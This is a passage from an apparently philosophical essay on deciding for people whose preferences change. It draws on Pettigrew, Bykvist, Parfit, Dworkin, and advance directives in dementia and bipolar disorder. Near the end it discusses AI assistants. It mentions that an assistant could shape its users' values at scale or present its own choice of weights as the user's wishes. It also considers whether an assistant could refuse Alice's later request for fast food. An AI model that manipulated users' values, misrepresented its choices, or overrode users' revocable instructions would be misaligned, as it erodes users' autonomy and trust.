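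Each person made ten choices for themselves and ten for either their friend or a stranger, and the researchers carried out one of the twenty, picked at random. Because the work was unpleasant, doing more of it now was the patient choice. When each minute of work now replaced exactly one minute later, people put about 39 of the 60 minutes into the first session. They were slightly less patient when choosing for others.

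| What the chooser knew | For a friend, compared with oneself | For a stranger, compared with oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the other person's patience | 1.4 fewer minutes now | 2.8 fewer minutes now |
| How patient the other person said they were | 0.1 more minutes now | 2.5 fewer minutes now |

De Oliveira and Jacobson think the choosers meant well but believed other people to be more impatient than they were. Without information, 34 per cent of participants rated their friend as less patient than themselves and only 22 per cent as more patient. Paternalism seems a poor explanation, since a paternalist would presumably have made people do the work early.

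The evidence that information helps is weaker. The gap for friends disappeared when choosers saw how patient their friend claimed to be, but the change was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers also ran the two versions more than a year apart. And people's descriptions of their own patience didn't reliably predict how they divided their own work, so the information may have been of little use.

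Vlaev, Wallace and colleagues (2017), in *Other people's money*, also found that people were less patient when choosing for others. They asked 45 students in London to choose between smaller sums soon and larger sums up to 25 weeks later, for themselves and for anonymous students who were choosing for them in turn. Of the 41 students in the main analysis, 27 discounted more steeply for others. Their choices for others were also less consistent. Those who chose most erratically picked the later payment for others 68 per cent of the time, against 82 per cent for the rest. Random choosing alone would pull these figures towards 50 per cent. The researchers estimated randomness separately in their model and still found steeper discounting for others, but with so few people it is hard to be sure that they separated randomness from impatience completely.

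Other experiments point the opposite way. Shapiro (2010), in *Discounting for You, Me and We*, offered payments at different dates to participants in Ahmedabad, India, most of them low-income women. They chose for themselves, for a randomly selected partner, and jointly in groups of two and four. They gave a payment one week later about 2 percentage points more weight when choosing for a partner or in a pair than when choosing for themselves, and about 4 points more in groups of four. The difference was greatest when one payment was immediate. This fits the idea that an immediate reward is less tempting when someone else will receive it, though Shapiro's direct evidence on preference reversals was inconclusive.

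De Oliveira and Jacobson suggest that their result differs because they studied unpleasant work, whereas most earlier studies used money. That can't be the whole explanation, because Vlaev and colleagues used money and found less patience for others. An experiment by Felix Kölle and Lukas Wenner, which de Oliveira and Jacobson cite, used work and found less present bias when people chose for someone else. The experiment found no reliable difference in longer-term discounting, so people may be less present-biased when they choose for others and still misjudge how patient those others are.

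Attitudes to risk may also play a part. In *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2017) had people choose between a sure sum and a chance of £100. Among the 99 whose answers they analysed, choices for a stranger came closer to the average payoff than choices for oneself. The researchers suggest that people who seem more patient for others may just be less worried that a delayed reward won't arrive. The difference would then reflect how they allow for risk rather than their pure time preference.

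Whether a difference between the two sets of choices is a fault depends on the criterion. De Oliveira and Jacobson compare the choices with what the recipients would have chosen for themselves, so they say the extra impatience reduces welfare. By the same standard, the extra patience in Ahmedabad could also be a fault, though on the long-run criterion it could be an improvement. An assistant meant to follow a person's own preferences should at least find out what they are. Since the participants' descriptions of themselves were such a poor guide, it would do better to ask about a real trade-off, such as an hour's work today against an hour and a quarter next month, than whether the person is patient.

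## What if the user will come to value different things?

So far we have treated Mina's six scores as fixed and asked how much each should count. But if what is good for her depends on what she wants, and what she wants will change, her adviser must decide which of her desires to use before filling in the later scores. Temporal neutrality doesn't settle this, because it doesn't specify what would benefit Mina at 75 if she now hopes for one kind of old age but will want another when she gets there.

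Erik, a character in Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), has this problem. If he pays an extra £50 into his pension this month, the scheme will send him to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip now but probably won't enjoy it then. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare (not the Hare of the two monasteries) distinguished three kinds of preference that can come apart in such a case:

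- **Now for now.** Erik wants to ride a roller coaster today.
- **Now for later.** Today, he wants to ride one at ninety.
- **Later for later.** At ninety, he will want a quiet afternoon.

An assistant serving Erik's present aims counts the first two. An assistant trying to fulfil all the desires of his life counts all three, and has to weigh his present hopes for his old age against what he will want when he is old.

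Erik's conflict probably disappears once someone points it out, because he wants the trip only on the assumption that he will enjoy it. Other wishes don't depend on such an assumption. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, says he wants to be honest and healthy in the future even if he has become dishonest and lazy by then. An assistant can't treat a wish like that as a bad forecast, but it can ask people whether they would still want something for their later selves if they knew they would stop wanting it.

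### Can changing desires be added up?

Richard Brandt once defended the view that a person's good consists in getting what they want, but he gave it up because he thought it had no satisfactory way to deal with desires that change. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, illustrates the problem with the example of a man who has always wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party. A week before the party, his taste changes and he now wants easy listening. If we add up all his desires, the decades of wanting rock and roll seem to count heavily in its favour, so his friends should hire a rock band he no longer wants to hear.

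Counting only a person's present desires doesn't work either. Suppose someone wants to play pushpin, a simple children's game, but will lose interest tomorrow and want poetry for the rest of his life. A lifetime of pushpin wouldn't make him better off than a lifetime of poetry.

Heathwood's first repair is to count a desire as satisfied only if the person wants something and gets it at the same time. The birthday guest of honour then gets easy listening, and the other man gets poetry. But it is unclear how this repair handles desires about other times, such as Bykvist's wish to be honest later. Heathwood doesn't try to clear this up, because he prefers a theory on which well-being consists in *believing* that one is getting what one wants. On this theory, it is good for the guest of honour to believe for decades that a rock band will play at his party, and to believe in the final week that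 it won't. An assistant guided by it would have some reason to encourage pleasant false beliefs, which most people would not want.

Mariqueo-Russell, in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, thinks a simple time-matching rule also gives the wrong value to passing whims and long-standing desires. He proposes adjusting for a desire's stability, using its average strength and how long the person holds it. None of these repairs settles what an assistant should do when the choice itself determines which desires the person will have.

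### Judging each life from the inside

Bykvist imagines someone deciding whether to marry who knows that, whichever life they choose, they will prefer the other. If they marry, they will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage and think their own falls short. If they stay single, their standards will be less exacting, and they will wish they had married. We can represent their attitude to each life with a number, which is positive if they like it, negative if they dislike it, and zero if they are indifferent.

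| | Attitude to being married | Attitude to being single |
|---|---|---|
| **If they marry** | −2 | 0 |
| **If they stay single** | 8 | 6 |

Bykvist proposes judging each life by the attitude the person would have while leading it. If married, the person would rate marriage −2, and if single, they would rate single life 6, so it is better to stay single. While single, the person would rate marriage 8, but Bykvist thinks this rating is irrelevant to how good the marriage would be, because they would never hold that opinion while married.

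To reach this answer, Bykvist has to reject the harmless-looking principle that if someone would prefer one life to another whichever of the two they led, the first life is better for them. Suppose we swap the two numbers in the first row, so that the married person gives 0 to marriage and −2 to single life. This person would then prefer marriage whether they married or stayed single. But they would feel nothing for their life if they married, and would like it if they stayed single. Bykvist thinks the single life is better for them, even though they would slightly prefer marriage while living it.

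Bykvist's numbers take account of regret, because they measure what people feel about their lives as a whole. Dennis McKerlie gives the example of someone who is satisfied with his career but deeply regrets never writing a book that did justice to his best ideas. Bykvist agrees that such regret matters, but the single person's 6 already reflects any regret about not marrying, so subtracting more for it would count it twice.

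A more serious limitation is that Bykvist assumes a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life. He says he is setting aside conflicts between earlier and later attitudes. But people usually face these choices after years of holding values that one of the options would change.

Aneri, another of Pettigrew's characters, has to choose between training as a police officer and working in conservation. She values conformity a little more than self-direction, but police work offers so little self-direction that she would find it frustrating if her values stayed the same. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and she expects to value conformity even more if she joins the police. Police work would then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones.

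Suppose she scores conservation at 10 now and always would, while she scores police work at 4 now but would score it at 11 once she was used to it. If we compare only the scores she would give once settled in each job, she should join the police, by 11 to 10. But it is hard to believe that her present values are irrelevant to whether she should abandon them for a gain of one point.

### Pettigrew's weighted average

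Pettigrew does give her present values a say. He calls the value that a person places on an outcome at one time its *local utility*. To make a decision, the person should use its *global utility*, a weighted average of the local utilities from different times in their life:

global utility = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …

Each u is the outcome's local utility for one of the selves who would exist if that outcome came about, each w is the weight on that self, and the weights add up to 1. If Aneri gives her present self a weight of 3/4 and her future self 1/4, police work scores (3/4 × 4) + (1/4 × 11) = 5.75, below conservation's 10. She should join the police only if she gives her future self more than 6/7 of the weight.

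Pettigrew includes other selves because whoever decides today decides on behalf of the whole person. He compares this to leading a group of activists who have different aims. The leader may favour some members but may not ignore the rest. A person is therefore obliged to give every self at least some weight, unless that self's values are morally abhorrent. For example, someone who now finds eating meat indefensible can ignore the self who enjoyed it.

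If a decision will affect one future self far more than the person's other selves, the person may owe that self significant weight. The same may be true of a past self whose sacrifices still benefit the person today. Pettigrew's character Blandine spent years wanting to play in a band, then lost interest and committed herself to physics. She then receives an invitation to join a band and an offer to study physics on the same day. Parfit thought he could lose his reason to save Venice by ceasing to care about it, so he would presumably tell her to ignore the band. On Pettigrew's view, she may owe her earlier ambition some weight if she now benefits from sacrifices she made while she held it.

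Once people have met these obligations, Pettigrew lets them either give less weight to a future self whose values seem alien or spread the weights as equally as they can.

His main example is someone deciding whether to adopt a child. In the version he calls *Happy Parent*, this person slightly prefers to remain child-free but would come to love being a parent.

| Local utility in *Happy Parent* | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
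|---|---|---|
| Now | 12 | 8 |
| Later, if they adopt | 4 | 128 |
| Later, if they don't adopt | 12 | 8 |

With a weight of 3/4 on the present self and 1/4 on the future self:

- Adopting: (3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 128) = 6 + 32 = 38
- Not adopting: (3/4 × 12) + (1/4 × 12) = 9 + 3 = 12

This person should adopt a child, even though they would now rather not. Neither sum includes the 4, because it is a parent's rating of a child-free life they aren't leading. Pettigrew's method matches Bykvist's on this point.

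In *Unhappy Parent*, the person now likes the idea of being a parent and the idea of being child-free, but slightly prefers being a parent. If they adopted, they would be disappointed with parenthood, but they would like the thought of being child-free even less.

| Local utility in *Unhappy Parent* | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 120 | 128 |
| Later, if they adopt | 8 | 12 |
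| Later, if they don't adopt | 120 | 128 |

With the same weights:

- Adopting: (3/4 × 128) + (1/4 × 12) = 96 + 3 = 99
- Not adopting: (3/4 × 120) + (1/4 × 120) = 90 + 30 = 120

This person should remain child-free, even though they would prefer parenthood both now and later.

Neither result depends much on the exact weights. In *Happy Parent*, adopting comes out ahead if the future self gets more than 1/30 of the weight. In *Unhappy Parent*, not adopting comes out ahead if the future self gets more than about 7 per cent.

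### Being glad afterwards

An outsider who wants to influence someone's choice might appeal to what that person will think of it later. Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" test, applied earlier to the worker's pension, is an example. A nudge passes if a well-informed and clear-headed person would be glad of it afterwards. Pettigrew notes that we should ask whether people are glad to have been nudged, not only whether they are glad of the choice, because some would rather make their own mistakes.

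The philosopher L. A. Paul and Sunstein himself later found a problem with the test. Suppose a government nudges the person in *Happy Parent* to adopt. Once they have bonded with the child, they will be glad they adopted. But they will be glad because the nudge led them to acquire new values, so their gladness is poor evidence that the government was helping them pursue the ends they had before.

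Elizabeth Harman had already found the same fault in how people reason about their own choices. "I'll be glad I did it" is a sensible reason to go for a run, but it is a bad reason in a case that Pettigrew adapts from her. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. The risk will be gone if she waits three months, and she would prefer to wait. But if she conceives now, she will love her child and won't wish she had had a different one. She will therefore be glad she did it, and a nudge to conceive now would pass the "as judged by themselves" test.

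Deborah's later gladness is misleading because she would be comparing her actual child with one she never met. If she waits, she will presumably love the other child just as much. Pettigrew's weighted average avoids this mistake because it evaluates waiting by how she would feel if she had waited.

A natural correction is to require that the person also approve of the nudge beforehand. This protects Deborah and the person in *Happy Parent*, neither of whom would approve now. It fails in *Unhappy Parent*, where the person prefers parenthood by 128 to 120 before adopting and by 12 to 8 afterwards. They would approve of the nudge both before and after, although it would lead them into a life they barely value.

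Pettigrew therefore keeps both questions but answers them with global utilities. A nudge is legitimate if the person's global utilities favour it both before and after it happens. In *Unhappy Parent*, adopting scores 99 beforehand and not adopting scores 120. If the parent later puts 3/4 of the weight on the self they have become, the scores are 41 and 120, so the nudge to adopt is not legitimate. In *Happy Parent*, adopting scores higher both beforehand (38 to 12) and afterwards (98 to 12), so the nudge is legitimate.

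The second result is uncomfortable because a nudge towards adoption in *Happy Parent* was supposed to show what was wrong with the original test. Pettigrew accepts it and concludes that a government may sometimes nudge people into choices that will change their values. He argues that the person's own weights support the choice before anything has changed. But if they do, someone could explain this to the person instead of nudging them. A government designing a form can't discuss the decision with everyone who fills it in, but an assistant already in conversation with the person can discuss it with them, so it has much less excuse for nudging.

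### Who sets the weights?

Pettigrew's test requires an outsider to know how much weight a person gives to their other selves. He suggests looking at what that person says and has chosen before, and at what other people say and do. If most people give little weight to selves they don't identify with, and someone says they can't recognise themselves in the parent they would become, they probably give that parent little weight. This evidence is indirect, but it may be enough in cases like the two adoptions, where a wide range of weights leads to the same answer.

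Many people have never thought about the matter, so there may be no weights to discover. Pettigrew thinks a nudge can be legitimate if the person would settle on particular weights after thinking about it, and the outsider has strong evidence of what those weights would be. That evidence can be statistical and come from similar people. He thinks a government shouldn't nudge if nothing determines how the person would set the weights, or if it ignores how they would set them.

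Pettigrew objects to nudging in the second situation because he thinks a government shouldn't have the power to shape what its citizens value. He doesn't rely on the more obvious objection that nudging violates autonomy. Nobody chooses all their ends from scratch, and many liberals require only that people endorse their ends when they reflect on how they acquired them, as a happy parent might well do. Pettigrew extends his objection to any actor with great power over people's lives, and a company whose AI assistant advises hundreds of millions of people may well be one. A friend who encourages someone to adopt a child is one influence among many, but an AI assistant that favoured future selves could push a large part of a population in the same direction.

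An outsider may also disagree with the person about which weights are rational. Pettigrew thinks the outsider should nearly always defer to the person's own view of rationality, unless the person holds it only because of misleading evidence, such as a supposed expert's false report of what the research says. Deferring in this way would stop a paternalist from dismissing a person's weights as irrational just because they favour the present.

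Burri (2022), in a *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that the theory offers limited guidance because it leaves the weights so open. She contrasts two people who must each make a binding decision about part of their future pension. Fernando wants to give the money to charity but knows that he will later prefer to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Fernanda wants the portraits now but will later prefer to give to charity. (Parfit's Russian nobleman, who fears losing his ideals, raises a similar problem for self-binding directives.)

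If people should favour the selves they are most connected to, Fernando should choose charity and Fernanda should choose portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her later values because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this too, because it allows almost any weights that add up to 1. Either of Fernanda's choices can therefore maximise her global utility, depending on the weights, so the theory doesn't determine which she should make.

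Burri doubts that any decision theory could do much better. This may be acceptable for someone making their own decision, because setting the weights is part of deciding what sort of person to be. It is more troubling for an assistant, because an assistant that picks Fernanda's weights in effect picks her decision. Presenting the result as a calculation of what she wants would be misleading.

### Do different selves share a scale?

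The calculations also assume that a parent's 128 measures value in the same units as a child-free person's 12. Utility numbers normally have no fixed unit. If we divide both of the parent's scores in *Happy Parent* by 20, parenthood gets 6.4 and child-free life gets 0.2. The parent's preferences haven't changed, and parenthood still scores 32 times as high as child-free life. But adopting now scores (3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 6.4) = 7.6, less than the 12 for not adopting, so the decision depends on the choice of scale.

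Baumann (2018), in *What Will Be Best for Me?*, argues that in big decisions there may be no correct scale. His example is Simone, who can have a child or remain childless and expects to be happy with either choice. We could score each possible Simone's least preferred outcome as 0 and her most preferred as 1. But the two Simones would have different ranges of options in mind, so a score of 0.8 needn't mean the same for both. He argues that measuring happiness instead doesn't help, because how happy people say they are depends on their experiences and standards. He concludes that often neither option is better for her and neither is the rational one to choose.

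Bykvist thinks such comparisons are less mysterious. We understand the claim that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath, even if we can't say exactly what makes it true. Some comparisons also need no common unit. For example, an assistant can recommend a life the person would love over one they would hate.

Baumann's objection is therefore most damaging when a person would be content with either life. In those cases, a mistake would also have the least effect on how the person later feels, though it would still matter to someone who cares now about who they become.

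### What can an AI assistant predict?

A person considering parenthood may not know how much they would value being a parent once they became one. Paul calls such choices *transformative* because they lead to an experience that people can't fully imagine until they have had it, and that may change what they value. AI assistants might seem well placed to supply the missing knowledge, since they can draw on reports from many people who have made the choice.

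Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that AI systems can't tell people whether becoming a parent would be better for them. He assumes an AI system that has no biases and draws correct conclusions from its data, so a more capable model wouldn't solve the problem. He thinks the relevant data don't exist. Parents can rate their lives from 1 to 7, but they may understand the ratings differently, and parenthood is valuable to them for reasons beyond how much they like it. A film service can infer people's tastes from what they watch, but choices about parenthood are less informative because people make them without knowing which option would be better for them.

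Even with more personal data, a system would have to predict how much someone will value parenthood from other people's experience of it or from the person's own attitudes to other things. Brian Earp and colleagues have proposed a predictor for patients who can't make their own medical decisions, which would learn from the patients' emails and social media posts as well as from the choices of similar people. Villiger imagines applying it to parenthood. The system might know how many baby videos someone watches, but it could use that only by assuming that people who watch more of them value parenthood more.

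This seems too strict if Villiger means that such predictions can't help. Doctors rely on other patients' experience to tell a patient how much an operation will hurt, and the patient would be foolish to ignore them. An imprecise forecast can also be enough. In *Happy Parent*, with the original scale and weights, adopting is the better choice if the parent's later score is anything above 24, so the choice is the same whether the true figure is 60 or 128.

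Villiger also considers a "digital twin", an AI model trained on someone's personal data and then altered to simulate the effects of becoming a parent. The person could talk to it to get to know their possible future self. He doubts that this would work better than talking to a real parent who used to be much like them, since the twin would only be imitating someone who had been through it. His doubt seems reasonable, and a simulated future self might also be persuasive without being accurate. A user could easily mistake its enthusiasm for evidence of how they would feel as a parent.

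Villiger points out that predicting all of a user's future values exactly would still not settle how much weight an assistant should give them against the present ones. That is a normative question, and philosophers have given it several incompatible answers.

Villiger also discusses choices between options so different in kind that neither is better overall, yet they aren't exactly equal. A choice between becoming a doctor and becoming a philosopher might be like this. People can settle such a choice by committing themselves to a reason, for example that they want to take responsibility for others' well-being. Villiger thinks an AI system may suggest the reason, as long as the person recognises it as their own and adopts it. Simply asking ChatGPT which career to take and then obeying would not count as committing to a reason.

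People who haven't set their weights could set them in much the same way. An assistant could describe what parents and child-free people report about their lives, ask users how much they recognise themselves in each, and tell them roughly at what weights the answer would change. The person in *Happy Parent* might learn that adopting looks better unless they give almost no weight to the parent they would become, and that this depends on a rough comparison between two very different outlooks. They could then decide whether to accept that comparison and how much their future self should count. The assistant would still influence the result by choosing which reports to describe and how warmly to describe them, which is part of the wider problem of assistants changing what their users want.

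## Can an earlier instruction bind the assistant against a later one?

People who expect their values to change sometimes give instructions that they want others to follow even if they later object. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he no longer exists, and that the man asking for her consent is only his later self.

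By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to revoke the document.

### Who can release the nobleman's wife?

Normally, the person who receives a promise can waive it. There are exceptions, such as when a man makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend may ignore the begging because addiction clouds judgement. But when nothing clouds a person's judgement, Parfit says, most of us think they can always release others from promises made to them, whatever the promise was about. On this view, the husband can release his wife just by saying so. Parfit asks us to suppose that she doesn't treat his change of mind as proof that he can no longer think clearly. The husband is of sound mind and has stopped being a socialist.

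She may still feel that she made her promise to a young man who no longer exists. In that case nobody can release her, just as nobody can release us from a promise we made to a friend, now dead, to help his children. Parfit thinks his account of personal identity makes her view more plausible, though he doesn't claim it proves her right. If survival consists in psychological connections that come in degrees, it may be more accurate to divide her husband's life between two successive selves.

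Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that this way of thinking also undermines the young man's plan. Parfit holds that one self can't plausibly bind another by a promise. But the middle-aged man inherits the land, so if he is a different self, the young man has signed away land that wasn't his. Beck adds that the wife will also have changed over twenty years and may no longer owe what her earlier self promised. The husband has also kept many of his memories, traits and projects, so he may keep some of the young man's right to release her.

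Beck's most damaging point is that the less the husband has in common with the man his wife married, the less right that man had to decide what happens to the husband's land.

In *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, Brink denies that one self has replaced another. The socialist and the landlord are equally parts of one life, so prudence requires concern for both. If only one set of ideals has merit, the nobleman has reason to act on that one. If both do, he should look for a compromise, perhaps giving away half the estate. This is reasonable advice for the nobleman, but it is awkward for his wife, who would have to decide whose politics are better before she knew whether to keep her promise. An assistant that followed it would choose between the user's earlier and later instructions based on its own opinion of the user's ideals.

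In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard gives a more practical reason for treating a person as one agent over time. We each have one body to act with, and most of what we care about takes years, so we have to see ourselves as living one continuing life, whatever the metaphysics. She compares a person to a state, which exists because its citizens have adopted a way of making decisions together. The comparison suggests an answer to the nobleman's problem. A state can repeal its own laws, but it can't cancel a treaty by itself, because the other party has a claim under it. If the young man had promised the land to the peasants, only they could have released him. Instead he made his wife promise *him*, and he now wants to waive that promise. If he is still the same person and still thinking clearly, it seems he can.

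### Advance directives in dementia

The ordinary view gives less guidance when the person who objects can no longer make a considered decision. An advance directive is an instruction about medical care that someone gives in case they lose the ability to decide for themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes a woman who identifies deeply with her intellect and states that she doesn't want her life prolonged if she develops dementia. When she later develops it, she no longer cares about her intellect, and she enjoys gardening and listening to music. Suppose she catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

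The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that respect for her autonomy requires her carers to follow the directive. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) says we respect people's choices so that they can shape their lives around their own character and convictions. He thinks the reason can't just be that people know their own interests best, because we let people smoke even when they agree that smoking is bad for them. Someone with serious dementia can no longer shape her life in this way, so autonomy supports her earlier decision about how her life should go and not her present choices. Dworkin calls this *precedent autonomy*.

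Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later asks for one. After an accident, the man needs blood and begs for it. Dworkin thinks that if the man's mind is intact, the doctors should give it to him, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. If the accident has also deranged him, they should withhold it, on the assumption that he would be appalled once he recovered. He would have the same regret in both cases, so regret can't explain the different answers. Dworkin concludes that a decision stands until the person changes it while still in charge of their own life. He admits this can be harsh, since autonomy would require doctors to honor a patient's earlier refusal of treatment even if she now had dementia and pleaded to be kept alive, although he allows that they might have other good reasons to treat her.

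The analogy between the two patients is imperfect because the Jehovah's Witness will recover and have to live with what the doctors did to him, while the woman with dementia will never be able to mind how she was treated.

Dworkin answers this in his later book *Life's Dominion* (1993), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. He separates experiential interests, such as enjoying music, from critical interests, which are interests in seeing what one values become a reality, whether or not one experiences it. A sailor who loves his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, and Dworkin thinks it makes sense to preserve the boat for his sake even after he dies. In the same way, the woman's interest in avoiding a life she thought degrading is still her most important interest, even though she can't understand it now.

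Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, gives more weight to the patient as she is now. She argues that a carer's decision can affect only the present and the future, so the carer should do what is best for the patient from now on. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she maintains that carers should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she also argues for limits on directives because of our duties to people with disabilities and the shortcomings of deciding in advance. The woman who wrote the directive had never had dementia, and she may have expected a much more miserable life than one with afternoons in the garden.

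In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Agnieszka Jaworska disputes Dworkin's description of people with dementia. She denies that they can no longer form critical interests, or that they have all lost the capacity for autonomy. In her view, Dworkin conflates the ability to value something with the ability to act on that value in a complicated world. A patient in the middle stages of Alzheimer's may be too confused to organise a visit from her daughter but still care about her family, and not merely enjoy company. What she values now should then guide her care, and her carers can organise the visit.

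| Whose view | What the carer should serve | Should the doctors treat the pneumonia? |
|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | The values by which she ran her life when she was able to | No, as far as her autonomy and critical interests go |
| Dresser | Her interests from now on | Yes, while she can enjoy and take part in life |
| Jaworska | What she values now, if she still values anything | Yes, if she values something she needs to stay alive for |

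Dworkin's position looks like the whole-life view and Dresser's like the present-aim view, but neither matches exactly. A carer who followed temporal neutrality and added up the woman's well-being would have to count her happy months in the garden, which could favour treatment. To reach Dworkin's answer, the carer must also accept that her earlier values matter more than any amount of later enjoyment. Dresser is concerned with the patient's present and future interests, which can differ from what the patient wants, as when she pushes away medicine that would make her comfortable tonight. Jaworska comes closest to serving present aims, though only those that express what the patient really values.

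Others would protect present wishes more widely. *Advance decisions in dementia* defends some right for people with dementia to make their own choices, because doing so gives them a sense of liberty. Jaworska herself goes further in her encyclopedia entry. She thinks a strong interest in survival can outweigh the earlier directive even when the patient can no longer value anything, because a period of senility at the end can do only limited damage to an otherwise successful life. That seems right for the woman with pneumonia, but it is less clear for someone whose deepest conviction was religious and who believed a transfusion would be worse than death.

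### Directives in psychiatry

People with bipolar disorder often lose the ability to decide about treatment during a severe episode and regain it afterwards. Some would like to use a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract after the hero who had himself tied to the mast. The person writes it while well, telling clinicians to overrule any refusal of treatment in a future episode. Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, describe it as consenting in advance to involuntary admission and treatment. Unlike the woman with dementia, the person usually recovers and can then revise or revoke the directive.

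For *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (2021), Gergel, Das and colleagues surveyed people on the charity Bipolar UK's mailing list. They asked whether it was a good idea for someone to have their advance care plan respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed the survey, 719 (77 per cent) said yes, 90 (10 per cent) said no and 120 (13 per cent) were undecided.

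The researchers also analysed the reasons that 565 of them gave.

| | In favour (463) | Undecided (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts my thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| My thinking can still be valid when I am unwell | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Worries about writing or applying the directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |

One supporter who already had such an arrangement wrote that it "gives back the power to me". Many others described their ill selves almost as different people, whose wishes they didn't want anyone to act on. An opponent wrote that even when mad they "have the right to make decisions even if they are bad ones". Another, who enjoyed being manic and got a lot done, expected a psychiatrist to press them to agree in advance to treatment they didn't want. Some worried they might change their minds while well and forget to update the document.

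Among those who gave reasons, supporters were more likely than opponents to have been in compulsory detention (36 per cent compared with 25 per cent). But the sample may not represent people with bipolar disorder in general. Only 5.6 per cent of the 20,134 people on the list completed the questionnaire or a parallel one for carers, and those who gave reasons were mostly white British and well educated. The question also began with the statement that some people think the idea is a good one, and it mentioned neither force nor hospital. The survey measured opinions, so it can't show whether directives prevent harm.

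It is hard to decide when the directive should take effect. People want help early in an episode, before they do any damage, but at that point they may still be able to decide for themselves. Some writers have proposed enforcing directives whether or not the person has lost that ability. Most respondents seemed to assume that clinicians would step in only after the person had lost it, and Gergel and colleagues take this as evidence against the proposal. Respondents generally expected the loss to be obvious, and only twelve raised a concern about confirming it.

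### What the law asks of proxies

Some jurisdictions in Europe, North America and Australasia have begun to provide for self-binding directives. More often, the law has rules for a proxy, who decides for a person who can't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the orthodox legal view is that a proxy should follow the person's advance directive if there is one. Otherwise the proxy should try to work out what the person would have chosen, and should decide by the person's general best interests only if there is too little evidence of what they would have chosen.

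England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 makes best interests the standard throughout, but section 4 requires a proxy to consider the person's past *and present* wishes and feelings, especially anything they wrote down while they had capacity. The proxy must also consider the beliefs and values that would probably have influenced the person's decision, involve the person as far as possible, and consider whether they are likely to regain capacity. The section doesn't rank past wishes above present ones, so a proxy can side with either Dworkin or Dresser.

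Advance decisions to refuse treatment are stricter. If an adult with capacity refuses a particular treatment in advance, and the refusal is valid and covers the situation, doctors must respect it as if the patient were refusing now. A refusal of life-sustaining treatment must be in writing, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if the person's life is at risk. People can withdraw a refusal while they have capacity. It also lapses if they have done anything clearly inconsistent with it remaining their fixed decision. The Act doesn't state that they must have had capacity at the time, so a refusal might lapse if a patient with dementia plainly wants the treatment. Because these decisions can only refuse treatment, people with bipolar disorder can't use one to make doctors treat them later, though a written request would count as evidence of their wishes.

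Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires safeguards that respect their rights, will and preferences. The UN committee that monitors the convention has called for an end to both capacity assessments and involuntary treatment. Yet it also supports advance planning, and says that people should decide when their own directives start and stop applying. These positions are hard to combine when someone who asked in writing to be treated during mania becomes manic and refuses treatment. Respecting their will and preferences could mean following either instruction. Gergel and colleagues argue that the committee should take account of the many patients who want to arrange their own involuntary treatment.

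### Alice and the fast food

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a much more ordinary conflict. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her be healthier by refusing any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget what she said and help her order fast food. Should the assistant follow her original preference or respect her present autonomy?

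The arguments about dementia and bipolar disorder give the assistant little support for a flat refusal, because wanting a burger isn't evidence that Alice has lost the ability to decide. Dworkin defended earlier instructions more strongly than most, but he thought the Jehovah's Witness could override his own document as long as his mind was intact, even if he would regret it the next day. English law lets people withdraw an advance refusal while they have capacity, and agency law lets a principal revoke an agent's authority.

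On the other hand, refusing to order a burger is a much smaller interference than detaining someone in hospital. Alice can order it herself in a couple of minutes, whereas the nobleman can't get his land back without his wife's consent. The assistant would only be withholding its help, as she had earlier asked it to. If it also controlled her bank card, a refusal would be far more serious.

A simple rule would be that the latest instruction always overrides earlier ones. The assistant wouldn't have to judge Alice's state of mind, and she would never have to argue with it about what to eat. But her first instruction would be almost useless, because she gave it expecting to ask for unhealthy food, and it would lapse as soon as she did.

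Alternatively, the assistant could follow whichever instruction was more reflective, which would often be the first. But an assistant that sees only Alice's messages may not be able to tell which one that is. She may have given the first instruction in a panic after misreading a test result, then changed her mind after a long talk with her doctor. The assistant might also treat the change of mind itself as a sign of poor reflection, in which case she could never persuade it to follow the later instruction. Asking which preference she would *prefer* to have may not help either. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, points out that people's preferences about their own preferences often change at the same time as the preferences themselves.

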